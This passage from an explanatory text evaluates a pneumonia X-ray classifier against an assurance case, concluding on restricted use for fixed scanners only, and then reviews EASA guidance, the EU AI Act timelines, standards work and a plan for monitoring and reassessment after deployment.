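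| Flags at least 90% in each other group | Lowest, aged 65 or over: 95.8% (93.9–97.2%) | Yes | Combinations, such as older women, are untested |
| Flags at most 30% of X-rays without pneumonia in each group | Highest, portable scanners: 24.0% (21.6–26.5%) | Yes | As above |
| Covering markers changes at most 1% of answers | 15 of 3,000: 0.5% (0.3–0.8%) | Yes | Scanner traces elsewhere in the image |
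| Abstains on at most 10% overall | 870 of 12,000: 7.3% (6.8–7.7%) | Yes | The rate may rise in a bad flu season |
| Abstains on at most 15% in each group | Highest, portable scanners: 10.0% (8.6–11.6%) | Yes | As above |
| Abstains on at least 95% of images outside the domain | 294 of 300: 98.0% (95.7–99.1%) | Yes | Few of the 300 were children's X-rays |

The argument also depends on assumptions that affect every row. The labels have to be accurate, the developers must not have seen the test images, and the X-rays of 2027 have to resemble those of 2026. The hospital can support the first assumption by having a random sample of the X-rays read again, and the second with access records. It can't test the third in advance, so it has to monitor the classifier in use.

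People who build an assurance case tend to look for evidence that supports it, so the hospital should ask someone who gains nothing from approval to look for flaws in the case. That person might ask, for example, how many of the 38 missed patients were seriously ill, which the table doesn't show.

### The verdict

The claim fails, because the classifier misses too many pneumonia patients X-rayed on portable scanners, although it meets the overall limit.

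The hospital can still make restricted use of a classifier that fails a requirement if it can recognise the affected images beforehand and has a safe way to handle them. Here it can recognise them because the record states which scanner took the X-ray. If the classifier had failed the marker test instead, the hospital should reject it, because every X-ray has markers and it couldn't exclude the affected images as a separate group.

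The verdict is therefore restricted use. The classifier sorts X-rays from fixed scanners, and a radiologist reads every portable X-ray within an hour. On the test images, this arrangement would have reduced the number of missed patients from 38 to 10.

It would also have made radiologists read another 897 portable X-rays urgently for patients without pneumonia. At the claim's rate of 19 false alarms per missed case, the 28 avoided misses offset only 532 false alarms. By this measure, the hospital should have used the classifier everywhere. The group limit overrides this result with good reason, because a delay may harm these often very sick patients more than the average rate of 19 reflects. If the hospital finds the extra work too much, it could try a lower flagging threshold for portable scanners, but it would have to test that on new X-rays.

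The restriction creates a new claim, which the hospital wrote after seeing the results. On fixed scanners, the classifier flagged 920 of 930 pneumonia cases (98.9%) and 15.0% of the other X-rays, so it comfortably meets the overall limits. The hospital still has to recalculate the limits for women, men and the two age groups without the portable X-rays. It should then confirm the new claim on fresh images, as with any cue that an explanation suggests. It could run the classifier for the first three months of 2027 without changing the reading order. This would provide about 230 answered pneumonia cases, which is usually enough to show a sensitivity above 95% if the true figure is near 99%.

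### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators expect much the same structure. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026, it released a new draft of its guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends asking applicants to describe the system's intended function, operational limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring before discussing how to approve it.

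EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the tool. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, it may need no formal qualification. In the pneumonia example, a radiologist reads every X-ray, but this does not fully verify the classifier's output because nobody checks the reading order until a patient has already waited.

Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no numerical limits. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also protect the system against attacks such as adversarial perturbations.

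These requirements don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made it law in July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group, so the later date probably covers the pneumonia classifier. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

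One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow a *harmonised* standard are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

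The standards closest to this subject are still unfinished. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy and robustness parts of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The committee had probably done some of this work before then, because a draft from March already refers to a planned standard on robustness. That draft, CEN's *Artificial Intelligence*, covers the evaluation of computer vision systems and is due to be published in March 2027. It defines metrics such as precision, recall and ECE, and warns that a single universal metric would give misleading results. It also describes its metrics as measurements at one point in time, which don't by themselves guarantee stable performance in use.

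For now, a hospital can't cite a finished European standard to justify its limits for accuracy or robustness, so it has to defend them itself.

### Monitoring and reassessment

Monitoring tests the assumption that new X-rays resemble the old ones. EASA asks how an organisation will detect and manage falling performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan. The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

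The hospital can track some figures without labels, such as how often the classifier flags an X-ray or abstains. A sudden change suggests that the images or the patients have changed. But these figures can stay steady while errors increase, so the hospital also has to count the pneumonia cases that radiologists find among unflagged X-rays.

Suppose the restricted classifier answers about 77 pneumonia cases a month. At its tested sensitivity, it would miss about one. If the hospital investigates whenever there are four or more misses, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1% of months. If sensitivity fell to 90%, the chance of triggering an investigation in the first month would be 96%. For a fall to 95%, that chance would be only 54%, so the hospital should also look at totals over several months.

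The classifier can influence the readings used to check it. A radiologist who knows that the classifier did not flag an X-ray may look less carefully and miss the pneumonia that the classifier missed. The hospital should therefore hide the classifier's answer from the radiologist for a random sample of X-rays each month.

The hospital should decide in advance what will lead to a new assessment:

| Event | Response |
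| --- | --- |
| The developers retrain the classifier, the hospital buys a new scanner, or 2027 ends | The claim lapses, and the hospital repeats the full assessment before further use |
| A scanner gets new software or exposure settings | Test the classifier on X-rays taken after the change, and read these in the usual order until the results are in |
| Radiologists find four or more missed cases in a month | Examine the missed cases, and suspend the classifier if there is no clear and limited cause |
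| The share of flagged or abstained X-rays changes sharply | Label a random sample of recent X-rays and look for changes in patients or equipment |
| Somebody finds a new spurious feature | Test reliance on it with edited images or new X-rays, and add a limit to the claim if necessary |
| The department starts using the flags for another purpose, such as sending patients home | Write a new claim, because the costs of errors have changed |
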